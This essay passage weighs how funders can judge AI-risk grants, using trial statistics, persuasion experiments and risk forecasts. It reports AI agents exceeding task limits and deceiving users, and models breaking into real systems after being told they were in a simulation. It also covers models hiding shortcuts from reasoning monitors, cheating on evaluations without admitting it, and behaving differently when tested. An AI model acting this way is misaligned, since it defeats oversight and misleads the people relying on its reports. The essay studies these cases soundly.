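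Funders of prevention can measure intermediate results, such as how long a monitoring network takes to notice a simulated outbreak or whether AI companies adopt a safety test that a grantee designed. But an intermediate result can improve when the final one doesn't. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent sudden deaths. In a later randomized trial, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. The antibody levels that regulators accept for bird-flu vaccine are also intermediate results, but scientists understand immunity to influenza much better than they understand what would make an AI catastrophe less likely.

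A funder can also compare a grantmaker's forecasts with results, as Coefficient Giving already does. A common scoring rule counts success as 1 and failure as 0, then squares the difference between the forecast and the result, so a lower score is better. A forecast of a 70% chance of success scores 0.09 if the project succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. The average score over a hundred grants shows how accurate the grantmaker's forecasts were, but not whether her grants reduced the risk of catastrophe.

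A donor can also judge a whole portfolio instead of each grant, as supporters of hits-based giving recommend. If each project has an independent 10% chance of success, a donor who funds five has a 59% chance of seeing none succeed, while one who funds fifty has only a 0.5% chance. That should reassure a crop research donor who worries about achieving nothing. It is much less reassuring to a donor with fifty grants to prevent the same AI catastrophe, because if the catastrophe doesn't happen, she can't tell whether all fifty helped or none did.

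## What can trials show about work on AI risk?

Trials can show that AI models are able to cause certain harms and that a safety measure changes how today's models behave. They can't show that a grant has made a catastrophe less likely, because that would take thousands of years of observation.

### Three claims behind a grant

Funders of AI risk work usually rely on three claims: the danger is real, some measure makes today's AI systems safer, and the grant lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Each claim needs its own evidence, just as the antibody data on bird-flu vaccine could not show whether buying the vaccine would save lives.

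### Why nobody can test the chance of catastrophe

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year and a programme would halve it. Researchers usually want a trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. They also usually set a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm if the programme does nothing. The number of observations they need in each group is then roughly:

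n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the programme and p₂ is the risk with it. The 7.85 follows from the chosen power and significance level. With risks of 0.01 and 0.005, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.014875 ÷ 0.000025, or about 4,700 years in each group. The group without the programme would have about 47 catastrophes.

The same formula gives very different answers for other questions:

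| What the trial would have to detect | Observations in each group |
|---|---|
| A fellowship raises the share of applicants who enter a field from 30% to 50% | 90 applicants |
| A safety measure cuts a model's cheating from 4% of test runs to 2% | 1,100 runs |
| Nets cut child deaths by 17%, from 3% a year | 16,000 children for a year |
| A programme halves a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe | 4,700 years |
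| Shulman and Thornley's package cuts a 1.85% risk per decade by 0.1 points | 280,000 decades |

A bed net trial needs more than 4,700 observations, and more still if researchers assign whole villages rather than individual children. But researchers can follow 16,000 children at once, while they get only one observation of the world each year. They also can't use half the world as a control group, because a catastrophe that killed billions of people would affect both halves.

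A long period without a catastrophe is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so n years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly risks above about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ruling out a yearly risk above 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

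ChatGPT has been available for four years. The rule is too rough for so short a period, but the exact calculation puts the upper limit on the risk at 53% a year. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but four years without a catastrophe are not enough to rule it out. The calculation also applies the same risk to every year, although AI models are much more capable than they were in 2022. The record is even weaker evidence about human extinction, because people can only look back on years they survived.

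The rule is more useful for events researchers can repeat. If a model behaves well in all 3,000 test runs, its failure rate on similar tasks is probably below one in 1,000. But if customers give the model 10 million such tasks a day, it could still fail as many as 10,000 times a day. The tests also may not resemble the situation in which a catastrophe would begin.

### Experiments on persuasion

An AI model could escape control by persuading people to trust it when they shouldn't. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested how persuasive current models are, using almost 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In their first study, they randomly assigned people to discuss a British policy question with either an AI model or a human persuader. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

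The strongest human opponents were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the questions, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

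The models seem to have won by providing more information. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made far more factual claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. This was in effect a small trial of a safety measure, limiting chatbots' speed, although the slowed model was still as persuasive as an elite debater.

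Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and four and a half months after the donation study there was no detectable effect on a new gift. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an experiment with 3,160 people, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks it moved opinion by the equivalent of one point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

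These experiments are strong evidence that AI can change strangers' opinions in a short conversation, at least for a while. To cause a catastrophe this way, a model would have to pursue a harmful goal and reach people with power over it, such as engineers who decide whether to shut it down. It would also have to persuade them to do something they couldn't undo once the effect wore off. Researchers could bring the test closer to the danger by recruiting such engineers and staging the decision, but the engineers would still know they were in an experiment.

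### Incidents outside the laboratory

Real incidents aren't artificial in that way, but they are harder to count. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR judged that 25 of the cases involved both exceeding the task's limits and some deception. The list shows that such behaviour happens but not how often, because METR doesn't know how many incidents went unnoticed or how many tasks agents completed without incident.

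Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much a count depends on the search. The company had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured test connected them to the real internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. A scan of about 141,000 test transcripts found three such incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, and staff found a fourth incident while assembling records for METR.

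Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. By the rule of three, this result would put the rate of undiscovered cases that serious below one in 160 million, but only if the search caught every case. Anthropic's first search had not caught every case, and the second relied on a Claude model to judge other Claude models.

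People also disagree about what such an incident proves. Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter, according to a list of criticisms that the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Both readings have some merit. The models would have done no harm in a properly isolated test, but a model that attacks real systems because someone told it they were simulated is dangerous wherever people make mistakes. Four incidents are enough to justify work on preventing more, but they are weak evidence of how likely a future model is to deliberately turn against its developers.

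### Experiments on safety measures

Researchers can test a safety measure on today's models as thoroughly as doctors test a drug. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on warning people that a chatbot intends to persuade them. The experiment covered 60 British policy positions on which AI had been especially persuasive in earlier research. The warning reduced persuasion on every position by an estimated two points or more, while a label had only a small effect. A government that wanted to protect voters from chatbots could reasonably act on this result. The result is weaker evidence about a model that is trying to deceive people, because such a model would be unlikely to disclose its intentions.

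A test can also make a harmful measure look successful. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who counted only the open shortcuts would have recommended the penalty, repeating the mistake that doctors made with heart-rhythm drugs.

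This was an accident in one training run, not a planned trial, but it bears directly on future risks because developers hope to catch a dangerous model by reading its reasoning. Google now has evidence that some kinds of training can make that reasoning less informative. Nobody knows whether a model that learns to hide shortcuts would also hide a plan to escape control.

The security company Gray Swan compared how often different companies' models cheat on tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) uses 25 scenarios, with these results:

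| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The widest gaps between models are far too large to be chance, so a company choosing an agent for sensitive work has good reason to consider them. A funder learns less, because the models differ in too many ways to show which safety measure, if any, made Astra cheat so rarely. To find out, a developer would have to train two versions of one model that differed only in that measure, then run each about 1,100 times to detect a fall in the cheating rate from 4% to 2%. More runs would be needed if many repeated the same few scenarios.

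Cheating can also make the tests unreliable, because a model may seem to have solved a hard problem when it has exploited a flaw in the test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. CyberScoop reports that the models also failed to acknowledge their cheating, and that more advanced models were no more likely to cheat than others. The researchers think training methods are responsible. If they are right, better training could help, and developers could check whether it does on models they already have.

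An AI model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, a problem that does not arise in trials of mosquito nets. A good result could therefore mean that a measure made the model safer, or only that the model learned how to pass. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a similar complaint about the benchmarks that companies publish, since outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

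### Judgements about a whole system

Estimating the chance that a particular model will cause a catastrophe requires combining many such tests into one argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does this for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would probably do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour. If it had missed such misalignment, the company judges that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

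Anthropic can test parts of this argument, including how well its monitoring works, but other parts depend on experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

Errors in such an argument multiply. In a made-up example, the chance of hidden misalignment is 2%, the chance that safeguards fail is 30% and the chance that the result is catastrophic is 10%, so the overall risk is 0.06%. If each figure should be three times as high, the overall risk is about 1.6%, which is 27 times the first estimate.

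METR's staff reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, though they called this their best guess. They based it mainly on the models' limited abilities, rather than on good safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

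That verdict is useful for the models of July 2026, but it becomes weaker with each more capable model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, notes that Anthropic's own rating for this danger had already risen from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. An earlier METR review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), had called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 very low but not negligible. METR based its confidence partly on the fact that the model was already in public use, which is reassuring about that model but doesn't help in deciding whether to release the next one.

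A second danger is that AI will speed up AI research beyond what people can manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The reviewers and the company disagreed about the threshold even though they could examine much the same private evidence.

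Outsiders can't easily settle such disagreements. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, though it removed nothing. It let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Trials aren't always easy to check either. When GiveWell contacted net researchers, none replied. But readers of a net trial can at least see how many children died in each group.

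### Evaluations of grants

Few people have studied what AI safety grants achieve, and those who have mostly counted what the recipients did next. In 2021 Nuño Sempere used public information to review 23 grants made at least two years earlier by the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for AI risk work among other things. He judged about half at least as successful as expected, and found too little information to assess roughly a quarter. His review is a reasonable check on whether grantees did what they promised, though it depends on one person's opinion of the results.

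Fellowships are easier to track. In 2024, MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers, surveyed people from its first four rounds. Of the 46% who replied, 78% were working on AI alignment. The true share could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on what the others were doing, and people who had left the field may have been less likely to reply. Even 90% would not show that MATS caused people to work in the field, because those who apply to such a programme already want to.

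A fellowship with more good applicants than places could choose among the borderline ones by lottery, then compare the careers of those accepted and rejected a few years later. By the formula above, about 90 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 50% in the share who entered the field. A funder that dislikes lotteries can instead compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off. The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren did this in 2011 for American medical research grants, and found that a grant of about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over five years. One reason was that rejected applicants often found money elsewhere. AI safety funders who assume that their grantees would otherwise have done nothing could be wrong for the same reason.

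A funder could use a trial to learn which of two fellowships produces more researchers, and perhaps which produces better research. The trial would not show how much an extra researcher reduces the risk, or whether some of the researchers will end up making AI more capable instead.

Policy work is harder to study because there are few laws and many people who claim credit for them. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had played a key role in SB 53, a Californian law that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. An evaluator could ask legislators whether that is true, and count the incidents companies report under the law. A funder could also randomly choose which legislators receive a briefing and see whether their votes change, as Mullin and Hansen did with local politicians and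 news about flooding. Even if the briefings worked and more companies reported incidents, the funder would still have to judge whether those reports made a catastrophe less likely.

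## Are trial-based standards too strict for AI risk?

Funders are too strict if they require trial evidence that an AI proposal lowers the chance of catastrophe, because they would reject the best proposals along with the worst. But funders that drop this requirement need another way to tell good proposals from bad ones, and critics doubt that a reliable method exists.

A donor can reasonably specialise in programmes whose results she can check. She is mistaken only if she takes the lack of a trial as evidence that AI risk work does little good. A trial measuring whether the work lowers the chance of catastrophe would take thousands of years, so there would be no trial whether the work was excellent or useless.

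Standards of evidence also differ between fields. In health policy, evidence usually means randomized trials or careful observation of patients, while economic policy also relies on theory and forecasts. A central bank can't run two copies of the economy, so it sets interest rates using models. But it can check its inflation forecasts against results every few months, and a funder trying to prevent an AI catastrophe has no such regular check.

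### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI models improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no particular policy. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it.

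Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence for some dangers, such as harm from AI-generated media. For dangers that future models may pose, they have to rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. They considered only work published before December 2025, so the report does not cover models released in 2026.

Waiting makes sense only if better evidence will arrive in the meantime. A funder might learn a lot by waiting a year for a test of some safety software, but would learn nothing by waiting for a trial that no one can run. How much a delay costs depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a programme costs $100 million a year, a catastrophe would kill 5 billion people, and a funder puts off the programme for five years:

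| | Optimistic guesses | Pessimistic guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of catastrophe | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that the programme works | 50% | 1% |
| Share of the risk it removes if it works | 50% | 1% |
| Expected deaths caused by the delay | 62.5 million | 25 |
| Money saved per expected death | $8 | $20 million |

The delay is indefensible under the optimistic guesses, but under the pessimistic ones even an official who values a life at $14.2 million should not spend the money. The harm is irreversible in both cases, so irreversibility alone can't justify acting early.

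Donors who acted early believe events have proved them right. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving told Smith, in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that safety organisations such as Redwood Research clearly would not exist without philanthropy, and that things his colleagues predicted many years ago were now happening. He is not a neutral judge of his organisation's grants. Still, if donors had waited for AI models to misbehave, fewer people would have been ready to study the misbehaviour when it came.

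### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the ozone layer

A high standard of proof can also protect companies that profit from delay. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to postpone regulation long after it was needed. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later regretted helping to run such a campaign: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

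Casper and colleagues also print three unsigned statements and ask readers to guess who made them. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a scientist who opposed action on climate change in 1990, and one from members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024. The statements sound alike, but people with good reasons for doubt would use similar words.

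Tobacco is also an imperfect precedent. Nobody had randomly assigned people to smoke, but by 1964, when the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, researchers had dozens of studies comparing smokers with non-smokers. The industry was disputing strong evidence, even though that evidence didn't come from trials. Researchers have no such studies of AI catastrophes because none has occurred.

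The ozone layer is a closer match. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The prediction was broadly right, and the United States acted on it in 1978 by banning most CFC sprays, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. But chemists could test the underlying reactions in a laboratory, and no one has a comparably well-tested theory of how an AI model would escape human control.

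Casper and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that the existing evidence is lopsided, because researchers study what they can measure and companies publish what suits them. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it, so outside researchers could learn little from the episode.

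A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say the earlier successes led engineers to neglect warnings. At the usual 95% confidence, nine safe flights only rule out failure rates above about 28% per flight.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

Critics of AI risk work answer that without hard evidence, funders can only guess. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) examines how a forecaster might justify a probability of human extinction from AI. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past event is much like extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but the risk from AI depends on technology and politics,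 and there is no such model for those.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of prediction in other fields, put it at 0.38%. Participants argued for months and could earn money by persuading each other, yet few changed their minds.

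Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also doubt that you can tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true odds, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Each answers a separate set of questions about events ranging from near-impossible to near-certain. With one common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million questions to tell confidently which forecaster was better, and with another about a trillion.

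Those numbers are so large because the test mixes a few rare events with many ordinary ones. A funder could ask only about rare events. If a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and none of them happens, her forecasts are probably too high, because if they were right, there was only about a 5% chance that none would happen. Such a test would make forecasters more accountable, but it wouldn't show that skill at predicting earthquakes or coups carries over to AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection would still apply.

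In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities let us see who consistently predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, and support forecasts of what AI models will be able to do. They object only to basing public policy on forecasts of extinction. They accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, a group that seems to include foundations.

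Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. One reader of their essay replied that they can't be confident of either claim if nobody can estimate the risk. Another reader's objection matters more to funders, who even with a reliable probability of catastrophe would not know how much a particular policy would change it.

### Could loose standards justify anything?

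Under the break-even formula, a donor who would pay $5,000 to save a life should give $1 million to any project that lowers the chance of 5 billion deaths by 1 in 25 million. Almost anyone can claim a reduction that small. Both a laboratory trying to build safe AI before its rivals and a campaign to stop all laboratories from building it could make the claim. The donor would have to fund both, although each may be undoing the other's work.

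Supporters of AI risk work can reply that they don't accept every claim. They can discount rough estimates, as Karnofsky proposed, and make AI projects compete for a limited budget, so that an applicant who promises a 1-in-25-million reduction loses to one with a better plan. Competition prevents a donor from funding everything, but it helps her choose well only if she can tell which plan is better, which she has to decide mostly by judgement.

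### Grants that backfire

A failed bed net campaign wastes money that other programmes might have used to save lives, but a failed AI grant can also make a catastrophe more likely.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI using people's judgements of its behaviour, and some of them saw it as a step towards safer AI. OpenAI later used a version of the method to make ChatGPT, which set off a commercial race. Defenders of the research say that other companies would soon have found a similar method, and that chatbots would be harder to control without it.

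The forum post *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. According to the post, the company meant to build models close to the state of the art to study their dangers, without racing ahead of its competitors. By February 2026 it was worth $380 billion and was one of the leaders. Two major donors to AI risk work invested in its first large funding round in 2021, which Jaan Tallinn led and Dustin Moskovitz joined. Whether their investment made the world safer depends on what the other companies would have done if Anthropic had never existed.

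Doubt about whether a grant lowers or raises the risk weakens the case for it more than doubt about the size of the effect. Suppose a grant has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is one in 10 million, a tenth of the intended effect. If the chance of success is 50%, the expected benefit is zero, and at 45% the grant raises the risk on average. Few grantmakers could tell whether their own grant's chance of success was 45% or 55%.

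Treating every AI grant this way would be a mistake, because some kinds of work are much less likely to backfire than others. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and defences against known dangers.

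Narayanan and Kapoor contrast these measures with attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few companies. If everyone depends on the same few models, a flaw in one affects everyone, and only those companies' staff have the access needed for some safety research. This argument also rests on judgement, because a government might find it easier to supervise a few companies, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. But a funder who can't settle the question can still prefer an early warning system, which would be useful either way.

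### How large is the prize?

A donor can accept weaker evidence if the possible benefit is larger. Supporters of work to prevent extinction often point to the vast number of people who might live in the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that lowering the risk by one-millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, assuming humanity could otherwise last another billion years.

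Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such sums are far too high. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would have to keep its extinction risk below about two in a million per century. Toby Ord puts the risk this century at about one in six. A change that looks tiny in Bostrom's calculation therefore requires an enormous and lasting fall in risk, most of it beyond the control of anyone alive today.

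Calculations of this kind also tend to ignore other dangers. If a programme prevents a fatal pandemic, a war may still end humanity a century later, and the programme has then saved fewer future lives than its supporters counted. Thorstad reworks a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that lowers the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1% of its level. With one of the three published figures for that risk, the cost per year of life changes as follows:

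| Assumption | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18–$50 |
| Total extinction risk from all causes is 20% per century | $7,100–$20,000 |
| The same, and the programme lowers the risk only in this century | $35,000–$100,000 |

If the total risk is only 1% per century, the last figure falls to between $1,800 and $5,000. Either way, the programme costs far more per year of life than Thorstad's global health benchmark of about $100.

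Future generations may also be much smaller than Bostrom assumed. Thorstad cites a projection in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born.

The calculation implies that the more dangerous someone thinks the coming centuries will be, the less there is to gain from surviving this one. People who warn of very high risks can avoid this conclusion if they believe the danger will soon fall to a permanently low level, perhaps because humanity will have learned to control AI. Thorstad largely sets this possibility aside. It may be true, but it is a prediction about centuries to come, so a donor who relies on it adds another untested assumption.

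Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem by leaving out future generations, but their package then costs more per life saved than GiveWell would pay. Thorstad's argument therefore matters more to donors than to governments. An official can justify prevention by counting only people alive today, while a donor who compares it with bed nets usually has to count future generations or be very optimistic about what the work achieves.

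### Paying for research and imposing rules

A government that bans an AI model burdens companies and users, many of whom may not believe in the danger, whereas someone who funds a useless study mostly wastes her own money. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would therefore want a stronger justification for requiring licences to develop AI models than for funding defences against AI risks.

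They want governments to spend more on research into AI risks, although they would put more of it into questions such as how criminals actually use AI. So even two of the best-known critics of extinction forecasts don't think governments should wait for proof of the danger before funding research.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is procedural. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to pass process rules, because those produce evidence.

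California has treated safety requirements and reporting duties for AI developers differently. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required large AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut down their models. He said the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly imposes reporting duties.

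Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence, such as registering the most advanced models, having outsiders assess their risks and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine and Britain only one, its AI institute. Without such measures, some of the evidence may never exist. They quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer describes a possible design fault in an email, an opposing lawyer could use it in court.

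Companies may object that this documentation is a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of it, but this doesn't answer the objection for smaller firms, which have made no such promises. Others may fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, and they think it would be strange to protect a democracy from information about the products it uses.

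Their paper partly attacks a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, who argued that highly committal policies should require strong evidence of risk. Casper and colleagues found the article's proposals vague and pointed out that five of its authors had ties to AI businesses that it did not disclose. Readers should have been told, but the ties don't make the argument wrong. The two groups also disagree less than the attack suggests, since both would require more evidence for a ban than for a duty to report.

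A government that can't yet justify a strict rule can decide in advance what evidence would justify one. It might announce that if a model helps untrained people complete the hardest steps in making a dangerous virus, the developer must add safeguards before releasing it. People who disagree about whether or when the danger will arrive can still agree on the test. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies went further and added safeguards to new models before they had proof of danger, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

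### Four standards for one grant

A donor who stops requiring trials of the final outcome can still ask for a lot of evidence. Suppose a university team wants $6 million over three years to build a monitor, software that watches AI agents and stops them if they try to disable human oversight. The team hopes AI companies will adopt it.

With staged funding, the foundation pays $1 million for a prototype. It releases another $2 million only if the prototype catches most of the sabotage that testers plant, and the last $3 million only if a company then agrees to try it. If the team has a 30% chance of meeting the first condition and then a 50% chance of meeting the second, the foundation will spend about $2 million on average instead of the full $6 million. However, a team may design its prototype just to pass the tests.

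Before the first payment, the foundation would ask several outsiders how likely a major AI company is to be using the monitor within three years, and would later score their forecasts. It would have to define "using" carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters put the chance at 96%, but the question defined intelligence by results in graduate exams. The foundation should also ask how likely companies are to build a similar monitor without the grant, although it can't score those answers if it makes the grant.

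In an adversarial review, the foundation pays a well-informed critic to argue against the project. The critic might argue that companies will release riskier models because they trust the monitor, or that they will use its alarms in training and so teach models to hide their intentions. The critic has to be independent, which is difficult in a small field. TNW points out that much of the new money for AI safety comes from the founders, employees or corporate budgets of the same few AI companies. Few people changed their minds in the forecasting tournament, so the foundation shouldn't expect the two sides to agree, but it can ask each side to write down beforehand what result would change its mind.

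A component trial tests the monitor itself. Researchers give agents tasks in which sabotage is possible and randomly assign each run to the new monitor or to one a company already uses. If the old monitor stops 60% of sabotage attempts and the new one stops 80%, about 80 attempts in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. This is the closest the project can come to a bed net trial, though it covers only the kinds of sabotage that today's models attempt or that testers think of.

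| Standard | Would accept | Would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Staged funding | The monitor, with $1 million to begin with | Work that produces nothing to check for many years |
| Scored forecasts | The monitor, if outsiders think a company is likely enough to adopt it | A promise to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4.9%, which nobody could score |
| Adversarial review | The monitor, if the team has a good answer to the likely harms | The monitor, if it would mainly help companies justify riskier releases |
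| Component trials | The monitor, once a prototype has beaten the existing one | The monitor before there is a prototype |

The foundation can combine all four methods. An adversarial review costs little and could stop a harmful project before it starts, so it makes sense to do that first. A component trial fits naturally at the end of the first stage, when the foundation has risked only $1 million. Forecasts become more useful as the foundation makes more grants, because one result is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy.

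The next applicant might want to study how countries could check one another's compliance with an AI treaty. Researchers could test inspection equipment, but they can't randomly assign treaties to governments. If the foundation required a component trial for every grant, it would fund monitors and neglect treaties, however promising. It could instead pay for the first year, ask a former arms inspector to criticise the plan, and keep the grant small until there was something to test.

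## Is government spending on prevention too loose?

Governments often fail to check whether prevention works, even when checking would be cheap. Overspending on prevention is harder to show, although the United States very probably spent too much on counter-terrorism after 2001.

Government spending on prevention can be too loose because the government spends too much or because it checks too little. A department can give too much money to a programme it has tested carefully, or a sensible sum to one it has never tested. Economists judge the amount by comparing the cost with the expected benefit. Auditors judge the scrutiny by asking what officials could have found out before they paid, or before they paid again, and whether they tried.

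### Counter-terrorism after 2001

By 2009 American federal, state and local governments were spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart asked how many attacks this money would have to prevent. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, used a form of break-even analysis:

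attacks needed per year = added cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

They considered an attack like the car bomb that failed to go off in New York's Times Square in 2010, and assumed that a successful one would cost $100 million. They also assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public removed half the risk of terrorism, and the new spending another 45%. The formula then gives $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 attacks a year.

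Mueller and Stewart originally described 1,667 as the number of attacks that the new spending had to stop. In *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (2014), they described it more accurately as the number of successful attacks there would have to be each year if the country had no security measures at all. The new spending would have to stop 45% of them, which is 750 a year, or about two a day.

Fewer attacks are needed if each one does more damage:

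| Type of attack | Assumed loss | Attacks needed without any security |
|---|---|---|
| Times Square car bomb | $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year |
| September 11 | $200 billion | About one a year |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal | $5 trillion | One every 30 years |

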